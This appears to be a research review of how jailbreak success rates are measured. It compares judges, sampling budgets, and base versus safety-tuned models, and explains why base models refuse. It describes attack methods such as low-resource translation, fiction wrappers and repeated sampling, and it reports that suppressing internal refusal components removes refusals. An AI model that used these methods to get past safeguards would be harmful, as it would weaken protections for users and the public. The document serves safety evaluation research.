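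On JailbreakQR, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. The order was the same on JailMeter-Eva, where JADES reached 95.2% and StrongREJECT 93.0%. JADES also had the lowest false-positive rate, which is the share of unsuccessful responses that a judge wrongly counts as successes. Its rate was 5.8% on JailbreakQR and 3.9% on JailMeter-Eva.

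Accuracy can hide serious errors when successes are rare. Only 73 of the 330 responses in JailMeter-Eva were real successes, so a judge that labelled every response a failure would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on this set, but only 64.7% of the responses it counted as successes were real ones. Mu's figures imply that it found 55 of the 73 successes, missed 18, and wrongly flagged 30 of the 257 failures, a false-positive rate of about 12%.

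The resulting ASR would be 25.8%, close to the true 22.1%, because the missed successes offset most of the false ones. A judge can therefore match a human count of ASR while often being wrong about individual responses. The errors may not cancel on another model.

Chu and colleagues reported 98.5% agreement for JADES on JailbreakQR, where Mu measured 92.3%. The most likely reason for the difference is that Mu ran JADES with a different language model. A judge's published accuracy applies to the combination of instructions, model and cut-off that was tested, so researchers who change one part need to validate the judge again. Mu also warns that each set came from a team that had proposed one of the judges, so the labels may reflect that team's idea of success. This matters less for the overall ranking, because JADES led on both sets, one of which came from a different team.

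### One set of requests, three scoring methods

Nguyen and colleagues' October 2026 study shows how these choices affect a result. They sent 50 AdvBench requests, chosen to avoid near-duplicates, to the open-weight chat models Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They scored the responses with keyword matching, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a rubric judge (Qwen3-30B using the StrongREJECT instructions). The ASRs for direct requests with one response each were as follows.

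| Scoring method | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 30% | 8% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Rubric judge | 0% | 24% | 0% |

Keyword matching and the rubric judge nearly agree here. Across all three models, keyword matching counted 19 successes in 150 and the rubric judge counted 12. This fits Lin and colleagues' hand check, since a chat model given a plain request usually either refuses in familiar words or answers.

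The agreement broke down when Nguyen and colleagues used attacks. Averaged over eight attacks, the ASR was 68.3% by keyword matching, 20.0% by the classifier and 26.8% by the rubric judge. The largest difference came from an attack that translated the requests into four languages with little training data and translated the responses back into English. Keyword matching counted 144 successes in 150 (96.0%), which ranked the attack first of the eight, while the rubric judge counted 4 (2.7%), which ranked it last.

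Nguyen and colleagues found the reason when they read Vicuna's responses. In 31 of 50, the model had only translated the request back into English, apparently treating translation as the task. When asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, for example, it returned a garbled version of that request. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it gives the user nothing new. The attack was also allowed four responses per request, one for each language, and counted as successful if any of them lacked a refusal phrase.

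The classifier gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7%, so a trained judge can make the same mistake. For another attack, which wrapped the requests in science fiction, the classifier found no successes while the rubric judge found 56 in 150, so neither judge is always stricter. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate their rubric judge against human labels, so its figures can't be treated as ground truth either, but the translated responses leave little doubt that keyword matching was badly wrong about the translation attack.

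### Asking the same question 100 times

In the experiment described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues sent each unchanged request to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times. The ASR rose from zero to 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the trained classifier and 50% by the rubric judge. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each next token, to the default of a popular program for running open-weight models.

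If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$, which explains how a model's ASR can go from 0% to 100% without the model changing. If 4% of responses lack a refusal phrase, the expected ASR is 4% with one try and 98% with 100. Llama could therefore reach 100% just by occasionally writing a response without a listed phrase. Some of these responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

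Researchers cannot reliably work backwards from the ASR to $p$, because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. If every request has a 1% chance of success per try, the expected ASR after 100 tries is 63%. If half the requests have a 2% chance and the rest have none, the average chance is still 1%, but the expected ASR is 43%.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful requests under different settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

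False positives accumulate in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that marks 1% of unsuccessful responses as successful would produce an ASR of about 39.5% after 50 tries per request, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. By the same arithmetic, a false-positive rate of 0.7% is enough to produce 50% after 100 tries, so the rubric judge's 50% could in principle consist entirely of errors.

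The main reason to think that most of the successes were real is the informal check by hand, which put the success rate at about 42%. One person judged the responses, without written criteria. If the estimate is roughly right, a model with a perfect score on the usual single-response test gave a harmful answer to about two in five requests when someone kept asking.

### Why false positives matter most for aligned models

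Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful answers. Let $R$ be the judge's recall, the share of harmful answers that it detects, and $F$ its false-positive rate. The judge counts a share $R$ of the harmful answers as successes, plus a share $F$ of everything else. On average, the observed rate is:

$$\text{observed rate}=\alpha R+(1-\alpha)F$$

An aligned model gives few harmful answers, so $1-\alpha$ is close to 1 and almost every response could be a false positive. The table uses a recall of 92% and a false-positive rate of 3.9%, which Mu's results imply for JADES on JailMeter-Eva.

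| True rate | Observed rate | Share of counted successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9% | none |
| 1% | 4.8% | 19% |
| 35% | 34.7% | 93% |
| 70% | 65.6% | 98% |

The best judge in Mu's comparison would give an aligned model with a true attack success rate of 1% a measured rate of almost 5%. For a model with a true rate of 70%, the measured rate would be slightly too low, mainly because the judge misses some harmful answers.

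If a judge makes the same errors on both models, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives a simple result:

$$\text{observed gap}=(R-F)\times\text{true gap}$$

If two models had true attack success rates of 70% and 1%, these error rates would shrink the measured gap from 69 points to about 61, and the ratio from 70 to about 14. Equal error rates on both models therefore make safety tuning look less effective than it is.

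These figures probably exaggerate the problem for direct requests. JailMeter-Eva contains no refusals, while an aligned model's responses to direct requests are mostly plain refusals, which are much easier to score. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, and it flagged none of 330 responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat as harmful, so its false-positive rate on responses like those is probably below 1%.

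Keyword matching fits the same formula, but its false-positive rate differs widely between the two models. In the invented example, it wrongly counted 45 of the base model's 65 harmless responses as successes (69%), but only 1 of the tuned model's 99. Because it makes most of its errors on the base model, it widens the measured gap between their attack success rates.

Researchers who know a judge's error rates can correct for them. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) recommends that papers report precision and recall on a human-labelled sample, along with an ASR corrected for precision. Precision is the share of counted successes that are real, shown in the last column of the table. Multiplying the observed rate by precision removes the false successes, and dividing by recall then adds back the ones the judge missed.

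The sample used to measure precision has to come from the model being scored, because precision depends on that model's true rate. If a researcher measured a precision of 98% on an unaligned model and applied it to an aligned one with an observed rate of 4.8%, the corrected figure would be 4.7% before any adjustment for recall. The aligned model's own precision, 19%, would give 0.9%. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend directly on the true rate, but they can also change if the two models' responses look different.

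### When two success rates are comparable

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its quantity accurately.

Their main example of incoherence is a paper that compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B-Chat and reported ASRs of 89% and 31%. For the first attack, the researchers generated 392 responses per request and counted a success if at least one passed. For the second, they generated only one response per request, so the comparison could not show which attack was better.

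Chouldechova and colleagues then sent Llama-2-7B-Chat 160 unaltered requests, with no attack, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a success. In another team's study, which also allowed about 50 tries but used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%. Many of the 160 requests were not really harmful, so the 83% is a poor measure of danger, but it shows how much of a published rate can come from the number of tries.

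A comparison between two models can be invalid even when both receive identical tests. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each model, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The average measured ASRs are 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because the judge has a recall of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first, but 90% and 30% on the second. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge's different error rates on the two models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report a judge's performance separately for each model.

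A judge can make more errors on some models than on others. Beyer and colleagues ran the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's small Gemma judge on more than five million responses. The gap between the two judges' ASRs varied by model and reached 24%, although all four models compared were derived from Mistral 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a team that found that a rule-based scorer and a GPT-4 judge both often labeled a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

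### Can these judges read base-model text?

Valid scoring is especially hard when comparing a base model with its chat version, because the two write so differently. The human-labelled sets described here contain only responses from models trained to answer. JailbreakQR used Vicuna, Llama 2 Chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and JailMeter-Eva used GPT-4o mini. Souly and colleagues' fourth model, Dolphin, had lost its safety tuning but still answered like an assistant. Judges' accuracies on these sets therefore do not show how well they score text from a base model.

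A base model may continue a request with more requests, turn it into a news article, or answer it and then move on to something else. It may also keep writing until it reaches the researcher's length limit. Mazeika and colleagues found that the measured ASR fell as models produced longer responses. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge caused this drop, since adding text to the end of harmful instructions does not usually make them harmless. If they are right, a judge could undercount harmful answers from a base model that rambles.

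Scorers may also err in the other direction, by mistaking text that repeats the words of a harmful request for an answer, as Nguyen and colleagues' classifier did with translated requests. StrongREJECT and JADES should make this mistake less often than most, because StrongREJECT's judge is instructed to ignore irrelevant content and JADES deletes it before scoring. That is a reason to prefer them, but nobody has shown with these data that they work on base models.

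Judge error could easily shift the biggest published gaps by several points, but it is unlikely to have created most of any of them. GPT-4 judged that the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of Qi and colleagues' requests. If the true rate were only half of that, GPT-4 would have had to flag at least 52% of the harmless responses. The JailbreakBench judge, one of the weaker ones in Mu's comparison, wrongly flagged about 12% of harmless responses on JailMeter-Eva. If GPT-4 had the same false-positive rate and perfect recall, the true rate would be about 64%. Smaller gaps, and any gap measured by keyword matching, are much less reliable.

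Checking the judge would take little work. Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone with a new attack or defence read a sample of about 100 responses to confirm that the judge still works. Responses from a base model differ just as much from the judge's usual input, so the same check makes sense for them. If the judge flagged none of 100 base-model responses that a person had rated harmless, its false-positive rate on such text would probably be below 3%.

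## How large is the gap between base and safety-tuned models?

In published tests that give the same harmful requests to a base model and its tuned version, the gap between the two ranges from 2.5 to 83 percentage points. The range is wide partly because the models differ, and partly because the tests use different requests, score responses differently and do not all measure the same thing.

### Matched comparisons on direct requests

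Two of the comparisons below date from the summer of 2026. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* includes a control test of three base models and their Instruct versions on the 200 harmful requests in GuidedBench. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested 14 open-weight models, including two base models and their Instruct versions, on 20 requests from JailbreakBench. In every row, the tuned model has had instruction tuning as well as safety tuning.

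| Test | Requests | Scoring | Quantity | Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 330, HEx-PHI | GPT-4 as judge | Harmful-answer rate | Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 0% |
| Qi and colleagues | 330, HEx-PHI | GPT-4 as judge | Harmful-answer rate | Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 2.1% |
| Latif and colleagues | SORRY-Bench | Each response marked safe or unsafe | Share of unsafe answers | Olmo 3 7B | 39.0% | 3.9% |
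| *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* | 200, GuidedBench | Refused or not | Refusal rate | Qwen3.5-9B | 97.5% | 100% |
| *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* | 200, GuidedBench | Refused or not | Refusal rate | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 96.0% |
| *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* | 200, GuidedBench | Refused or not | Refusal rate | Ministral-3-8B | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| Messenger | 20, JailbreakBench | Refusal phrases in the first 250 characters | Compliance rate | Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 57% |
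| Messenger | 20, JailbreakBench | Refusal phrases in the first 250 characters | Compliance rate | Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 30% |

These rows do not form a ranking. A higher figure means a more cautious model in the GuidedBench rows but a less cautious one in all the others. Subtracting the refusal rates from 100% gives only a rough upper limit on the share of harmful answers.

The gap for the same pair of models can also vary widely between tests. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is 48.5 points on GuidedBench and 18 points in Messenger's test. Chance could explain much of that difference, because with 20 requests per model the sampling error on such a gap is nearly 30 points either way.

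The three GuidedBench pairs are comparable with one another, but the gap is 2.5 points for Qwen, 48.5 for Llama and 56 for Ministral. Most of the variation comes from the base models, whose refusal rates span 68 points, compared with 14.5 for the Instruct versions. Qwen's base model already refused all but five of the 200 requests, so tuning could raise its refusal rate by at most 2.5 points, and the small gap doesn't show that the tuning was weak.

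If we measure the relative reduction instead, the order of the three models reverses. Tuning removed all of Qwen's non-refusals, 92% of Llama's (from 52.5% to 4.0%) and 79% of Ministral's (from 70.5% to 14.5%). Ministral has the widest gap, but its tuned version also refuses least. Anyone choosing a model to deploy needs the tuned version's non-refusal rate, because a wide gap may only mean that the base model was very permissive.

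### How much aligned models differ

Some aligned models do far worse than Ministral. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, October 2026) reported how five small chat models responded to 300 harmful requests in plain English. A language model wrote the requests, 50 in each of six categories adapted from HarmBench. A simple rule identified short refusals, and a much larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, judged the other responses.

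| Chat model | Harmful-answer rate on 300 requests |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.33% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.00% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.00% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B had an attack success rate of 1%, but Maddula reports it separately because part of its run used different settings. The five models in the table average 22.9%, but none of them has a rate close to that. Mistral produced 273 of the 343 harmful answers, and without it the average falls to 5.8%. Mistral's high rate can't be explained by its size, since Llama 3.1 8B is nearly the same size as Mistral 7B and had a much lower rate.

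The automatic scoring looks reliable enough to measure differences this large. A human annotator labelled 100 responses drawn at random from the whole study, which also included altered versions of the requests. The annotator agreed with the automatic judge on 93 of them, including all 14 that the judge had labelled harmful.

The smaller differences in the table are less certain. Maddula used compressed versions of the models and collected one response per request. Maddula also told the Gemma and Mistral models, but not the Llama models, to answer in at most 75 words. The instruction could have raised or lowered Gemma's rates. It probably doesn't explain Mistral's 91%, because both Gemma models were given it too and stayed at 12% or below.

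Messenger tests a wider range of models, including base models, instruction-tuned models, "uncensored" models fine-tuned to comply, and edited models whose weights were altered to suppress refusals.

| Group | Compliance rate on 20 requests |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned (7) | Gemma 2 9B 5%, Gemma 2 2B 15%, Llama 3.2 3B 30%, Qwen2.5 7B 38%, Llama 3.1 8B 57%, Llama 3.2 1B 57%, Mistral 7B v0.3 95% |
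| Base (2) | Llama 3.1 8B 75%, Llama 3.2 3B 88% |
| Uncensored (3) | 82%, 95%, 97% |
| Edited (2) | Llama 3.1 8B 93%, Gemma 2 9B 100% |

Each model was tested on only 20 requests, so one request moves its rate by five points, and differences of 10 or 20 points between models mean little. Partial compliance seems to count as half, since one model that complied with 19 of the 20 has a rate of 97%. The instruction-tuned models range from 5% to 95%, which is much too wide a spread to be chance. They also overlap with the base models, since Mistral's instruction-tuned model complied more often than either base model.

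Both base models had lower attack success rates than four of the five uncensored and edited models. A researcher who wants to know how a model behaves with as few refusals as possible may therefore be misled by testing its base version.

Llama 3.1 8B complied with 57% of Messenger's requests but only 0.67% of Maddula's, a difference far beyond sampling error. Phrase matching may explain some of it, since it counts a safe reply without a stock refusal as compliance. The requests also differ, as Messenger's include categories such as expert advice and government decision-making, which a model may have better reason to answer than a request for malware.

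Gemma 2 9B showed the opposite pattern, with a rate of 5% in Messenger's test and 12% in Maddula's. Whether Gemma or Llama is safer therefore depends on the test, and no single correction factor would convert one set of rates into the other.

The studies do agree that Mistral's chat model had a high attack success rate, at 95% in Messenger's test, 91% in Maddula's and about 70% in *Refuse without Refusal*. Messenger also measured how clearly the models' internal activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The separation was 1.4 standard deviations in Mistral, compared with 0.5 and 0.7 in the two base models and between 4.6 and 8.4 in the other six instruction-tuned models. We would expect Mistral's separation to be low if it had received little safety tuning, but this is only supporting evidence, because one of the uncensored models had a separation of 5.5 and still complied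 with 97% of the requests.

The result of a comparison can therefore depend on which aligned model is used. Comparing a base model with Mistral would probably show almost no gap, while comparing it with Gemma 2 9B would show a large one.

### Results for larger, newer models

Nearly all of the models above have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the leading open-weight models of 2026 are much larger. Beam, which the company Reflection introduced in November, has 501 billion. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports rates of 88.9% for refusing or redirecting harmful requests and 81.5% for complying with harmless ones. The second figure matters because a model could score 100% on the first by refusing everything. Both figures are averages over the turns of a conversation, so they don't measure direct requests alone.

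*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another open-source model family, compares four models on 194 direct malicious requests for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. GLM-5.2 fully refused 71.6% of the requests, Kimi K3 69.6%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.8% and K2-Horizon 58.2%. Some of the other responses gave no real help, and the share of requests that received actionable assistance ranged from 22.7% for GLM-5.2 to 34.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These assistance rates are well above those of Maddula's better small models, but they don't show that larger models are less safe, because tasks for agents are a different test from questions in a chat.

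Government evaluators have found that the wording of a task strongly affects whether these models refuse it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, all of which stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused none of 10 tasks to develop an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with offensive cyber work when the request is not openly malicious.

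Other evaluators saw the same pattern. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This seems to conflict with CAISI's first result, probably because SaferAI's tasks tested ability without stating a criminal purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described its evaluations of recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards" in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, although DeepSeek V4-Pro refused occasionally.

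In another example, Kimi K3 fully refused about 70% of the malicious agent tasks in *K2-Horizon*. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the model helped with exploit development and offensive operations without objecting when two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested its hacking abilities for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

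It isn't obvious that a model should refuse such tasks, since security professionals develop exploits to test their own systems, and a task with no stated purpose could come from one of them. Still, the results fit Golchin and Wetter's finding that a low ASR on blatant requests is weak evidence of a low ASR on neutrally worded ones.

CAISI also compared GLM-5.2 with other companies' models on sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the US models and less often than the other Chinese models in the test. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the US models may reflect more than safety tuning. CAISI ran the US models with the extra safeguards that their developers provide to the public, which can include separate classifiers that block requests, while GLM-5.2 had no safeguards beyond its training.

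CAISI's assessment and the agent test in *K2-Horizon* compare finished models without their base versions, so they show how often current aligned models comply but not how much of their caution came from tuning. The matched comparisons of small models remain the better evidence on that question, though the gaps between their base and tuned versions may not carry over to models dozens of times larger.

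### What base models write when they do not refuse

A chat model that doesn't refuse a plain request usually answers it. In Maddula's test, the five models gave 1,500 responses to plain requests, and the judge classed all but four as either harmful help or safe handling. Responses from base models fit much less neatly into these two categories.

*Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how base models often fail to answer questions usefully. A base model may continue with more questions, repeat the original one, say that it doesn't know, or answer too simply to tell the reader much.

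To measure this, Wang and colleagues put 240 harmful questions to five base models and had GPT-4 rate the responses from 1 to 5 on several scales, including relevance (how well the response follows the malicious instruction), depth (how much evidence it provides) and detail (how technical it is). The average ratings for questions asked directly were as follows.

| Base model | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Depth | Detail |
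|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.93 | 3.75 | 2.01 | 2.18 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.70 | 3.50 | 1.92 | 2.15 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.55 | 3.86 | 2.21 | 2.02 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 3.05 | 2.59 | 1.38 | 1.52 |
| InternLM 7B | 3.25 | 3.10 | 1.63 | 1.62 |

The Llama responses were mostly on the subject but thin. A 2 for depth or detail is a low rating on a scale of 1 to 5. The 70-billion-parameter model did hardly better than the 7-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the main problem was a lack of instruction tuning rather than a lack of knowledge. Wang and colleagues warn against relying on this weakness to prevent misuse.

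The 68.6% harmful-answer rate that Qi and colleagues reported for the Llama-2-7B base model is compatible with these ratings, because a judge can count a response as harmful even if it is of little use to the person who asked. The two results can't be combined directly, since Qi and colleagues used different requests and scoring instructions.

The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how good an answer must be to count as a success. A researcher using StrongREJECT with a cut-off of 0.5, for example, would count few responses as thin as these, so the base model's rate would fall. The tuned model's rate could hardly fall, because it is already close to zero on most of these lists. The measured gap would shrink even though neither model had changed.

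## Why do base models refuse at all?

Some base models refuse most harmful requests (97.5% for Qwen3.5-9B on GuidedBench). This is surprising because researchers usually assume that later training adds refusals. If pretraining already produces them, a base model is a poorer example of an unaligned model than this assumption implies.

### Refusals before safety tuning

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) sent 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to three base models and their chat versions. The base models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (with Vicuna 7B as its chat version). Each model responded once to each request, always choosing the most probable next token. A response counted as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

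On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. The base models must therefore have been reacting to something in the harmful requests, whether the intent or just the wording, rather than apologizing at random.

The 48% is a rough figure because it comes from keyword matching, which Kissane and colleagues expected to miss more refusals in base models. They read through responses as a check. Some of the other 52% of responses only repeated the request and did not give a harmful answer.

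A member of Qi's team later told Kissane and colleagues that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B had also refused some requests. These refusals partly explain why the Llama-2-7B base model's harmful-answer rate was 68.6% rather than closer to 100%.

Newer base models show the same behaviour. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on 159 HarmBench requests. Llama-3-8B refused 55.3% of the requests, and a safety classifier marked 48.4% of its responses as unsafe. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 61.0% and 32.7%.

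The two Llama figures add up to more than 100%, so at least six of its responses were counted as both refusals and unsafe answers. Most likely, the model sometimes refused and then helped anyway, since the refusal check covered only the first 150 characters. At least ten of Qwen's responses were neither refusals nor unsafe.

### The internal refusal signal

Kissane and colleagues also studied whether base models refuse by the same internal process as chat models. While a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers had already found a pattern in chat models' activations that differs between harmful and harmless requests and largely controls whether the model refuses. They can strengthen or weaken this pattern and see how the responses change.

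In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, the pattern from the chat model also affected refusal in the base model. When Kissane and colleagues strengthened it, the base models refused more than 88% of harmful requests and began to refuse harmless ones. When they suppressed it, the base models almost stopped refusing. The pattern would probably not have these effects unless pretraining had already produced something very similar. In these two families, later training seems to have mostly strengthened an existing mechanism.

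LLaMA 1 does not fit this account. Strengthening the signal produced more refusals, but often of a different kind, and suppressing it did not stop the base model from refusing. Suppressing the base model's signal in Vicuna did not stop refusals either, but suppressing Vicuna's own signal did. Later training may therefore have given Vicuna a largely new way of refusing. However, LLaMA 1 is an older, weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request, so its limited ability could also explain the difference.

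Yu and colleagues found further evidence that base models contain components that produce refusals. They searched each base model for a small set of components, less than 1% of the total, that its refusals depended on. Disabling that set in Llama-3-8B eliminated its refusals and raised the share of unsafe responses from 48.4% to 91.2%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen components left the share almost unchanged, at 49.1%.

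The result for Qwen-2.5-7B is less clear. Disabling the chosen components raised the share of unsafe responses from 32.7% to 88.7%, but disabling random ones also raised it, to 64.2%. More than half of the first increase could therefore have come from general damage to the model.

### Chatbot text in the training data

One possible source of the refusals is ChatGPT. After its release in November 2022, people posted its responses online, and developers who later collected web pages for pretraining would have collected some of those responses too.

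*FineWeb*, Hugging Face's report on a large pretraining dataset, gives indirect evidence that web text includes chatbot output. The company counted seven expressions that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve" and "as a large language model", in successive collections of web pages. Their frequency was roughly constant until the collection labelled 2023-14, then rose steeply. People also write "delve", so the count doesn't measure how much of the text came from chatbots, but the timing of the rise is consistent with the spread of ChatGPT.

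The style of the refusals is also consistent with base models learning to refuse from chatbot text. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 are newer than ChatGPT, and many of their base models' refusals read like a chatbot's. But LLaMA 1's base model also refused about half of the harmful requests. Its developers collected all its web pages before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and its other sources, such as books and code, probably contained no ChatGPT-style refusals. Chatbot text may therefore explain why newer base models refuse so fluently, and perhaps why they share a signal with their chat versions, but it cannot be the only reason base models refuse.

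### Filtered and synthetic data

Developers also choose and alter pretraining data. Readers commenting on Kissane and colleagues' post pointed out that Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce the risk of unsafe output. They also noted that Alibaba had used earlier Qwen models to write some of Qwen2's pretraining data, and had added instructions with answers. Text written by a chat model could easily include some of its refusals. Qwen 1.5 may have had similar data, though the readers had no documentation for that model.

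Kissane and colleagues accepted this as a limitation of their study. A "base model" may already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like behaviour, such as the instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining. But nobody in the discussion identified such data in LLaMA 1, which Kissane and colleagues considered a pure base model.

Filtering and synthetic data could also have quite different effects. Filtering only removes harmful text, whereas synthetic conversations can include refusals for the model to imitate. Experiments on pretraining data, described below, suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

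### Predicting what an assistant would say

The simplest explanation is that a refusal is a likely continuation of the text. When a user in a document asks an assistant for help with a crime, the assistant often declines. One commenter suggested that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

Another commenter doubted that a refusal was such an obvious continuation. A co-author replied that many refusals might come from ordinary sentences in which people say they can't help because they don't know how. Such sentences are common online and are unrelated to AI safety.

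This would explain what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which a model claims that it does not understand the request or cannot do the task. They saw these especially when they strengthened LLaMA 1's own refusal signal. Without intervention, the base model tended to refuse in short, blunt statements, while Vicuna gave long moral explanations.

Keyword matching gives the same score to "I'm sorry, I don't know how" and "I'm sorry, that would be wrong." Neither answer helps the person who asked, but a model that gives the first may simply be imitating people who don't know, without having learned that the request is harmful.

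However, LLaMA 1 cannot have been apologising regardless of the request. It refused about half of the harmful requests. The three base models refused 3% of harmless requests on average, so LLaMA 1 refused at most about 10% of those, even if it accounted for all the refusals.

A test of Pythia 12B gives evidence that base models refuse because they are predicting how an assistant would respond. A commenter had proposed Pythia because its training data, the Pile, is public. The model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the user and the assistant, and 100% when a short preamble described a chat between a curious user and a helpful, polite AI assistant.

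The preamble did not mention harm or contain any instruction to refuse. The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so the change in the prompt must have caused the increase. Pythia apparently predicts that a polite assistant will decline such requests.

Pythia's 100% refusal rate with the preamble is weaker evidence that it can recognise harm. The model often wrote nonsense, and many of these refusals reflected incompetence. Without testing harmless requests with the same preamble, we can't tell whether it refused because the requests were harmful or would have refused almost any request.

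These explanations are compatible. A base model predicts text based on its training data. LLaMA 1 and Pythia could have learned from human writing that people turn down some requests. Newer models could have learned the same thing and also seen many more refusals, worded like a chatbot's, in web and synthetic data. That would explain why old base models refuse and why recent ones do it more fluently.

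### Prompt format

If a base model's refusals depend on the character it is predicting, the researcher's choice of prompt format can change how often it refuses. Chat models come with a template that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Base models have no standard template, so researchers have to choose one.

Kissane and colleagues used a different prompt format for each family. The Qwen 1.5 base model worked with its chat version's template. The Gemma 2 base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given its chat version's template, so they changed the template's labels slightly. For LLaMA 1, they left out Vicuna's usual preamble because it might have prompted the base model to act like an assistant. The same preamble raised Pythia's rate from 13% to 100%, so keeping it could have changed LLaMA 1's rate substantially. They warn against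 putting much weight on the exact rates for base models.

Whether a base model refuses can depend on the first few characters of its answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers supplied those characters for an Olmo base model. It gave harmful responses to 0.2% of unsafe requests with one opening and 42.4% with a second that differed only in punctuation and spacing. Another opening made it refuse harmless requests too, such as one about stopping a Python process.

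That 42-point difference is larger than the 35-point gap between the base and finished versions of Olmo 3 7B on SORRY-Bench. The researchers were looking for openings with strong effects, so ordinary differences in format will usually matter less. Still, a base model's ASR depends on the prompt format as well as the model, so a paper that omits the format has not fully specified what it measured. Format may also help explain why the Llama-3.1-8B base model refused 47.5% of requests on GuidedBench but complied with 75% in Messenger's test.

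### An experiment with pretraining data

Comparisons of released models cannot isolate the effect of pretraining data, because the models also differ in size, age and design. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead pretrained their own 1.7-billion-parameter models, one on ordinary data and others on data they had altered to make the model safer.

The researchers first rated web text for harm on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5. They had a language model rewrite moderately harmful passages with an explanation of the risks, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which one speaker asks for harmful help and another refuses. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations, so that the refusals did not all come from an AI assistant. They also turned these conversations into articles about ethics, and inserted a special tag into harmful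 passages to help the model being trained recognise them.

To test the base models, Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as the beginnings of texts for the model to continue, which suits a base model better than an instruction does. The ordinary model had an ASR of 44%, and the safety-pretrained model 11%. Neither model had been safety-tuned yet, so the difference came from pretraining.

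Maini and colleagues then gave both models the same kind of instruction and safety tuning, and tested them on standard lists of harmful requests. The paper describes both models' ASRs after tuning as near zero. Anyone who tested only the tuned models would have concluded that the changes to pretraining had made little difference.

The difference reappeared after further training on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. The ordinary model's ASR rose to 38.8%, compared with 8.4% for the safety-pretrained model. The mathematics training undid much of the ordinary model's safety tuning, which fits the view that such tuning mainly changes the first few words of a response. This training undid much less in the model that had also learned about harm during pretraining.

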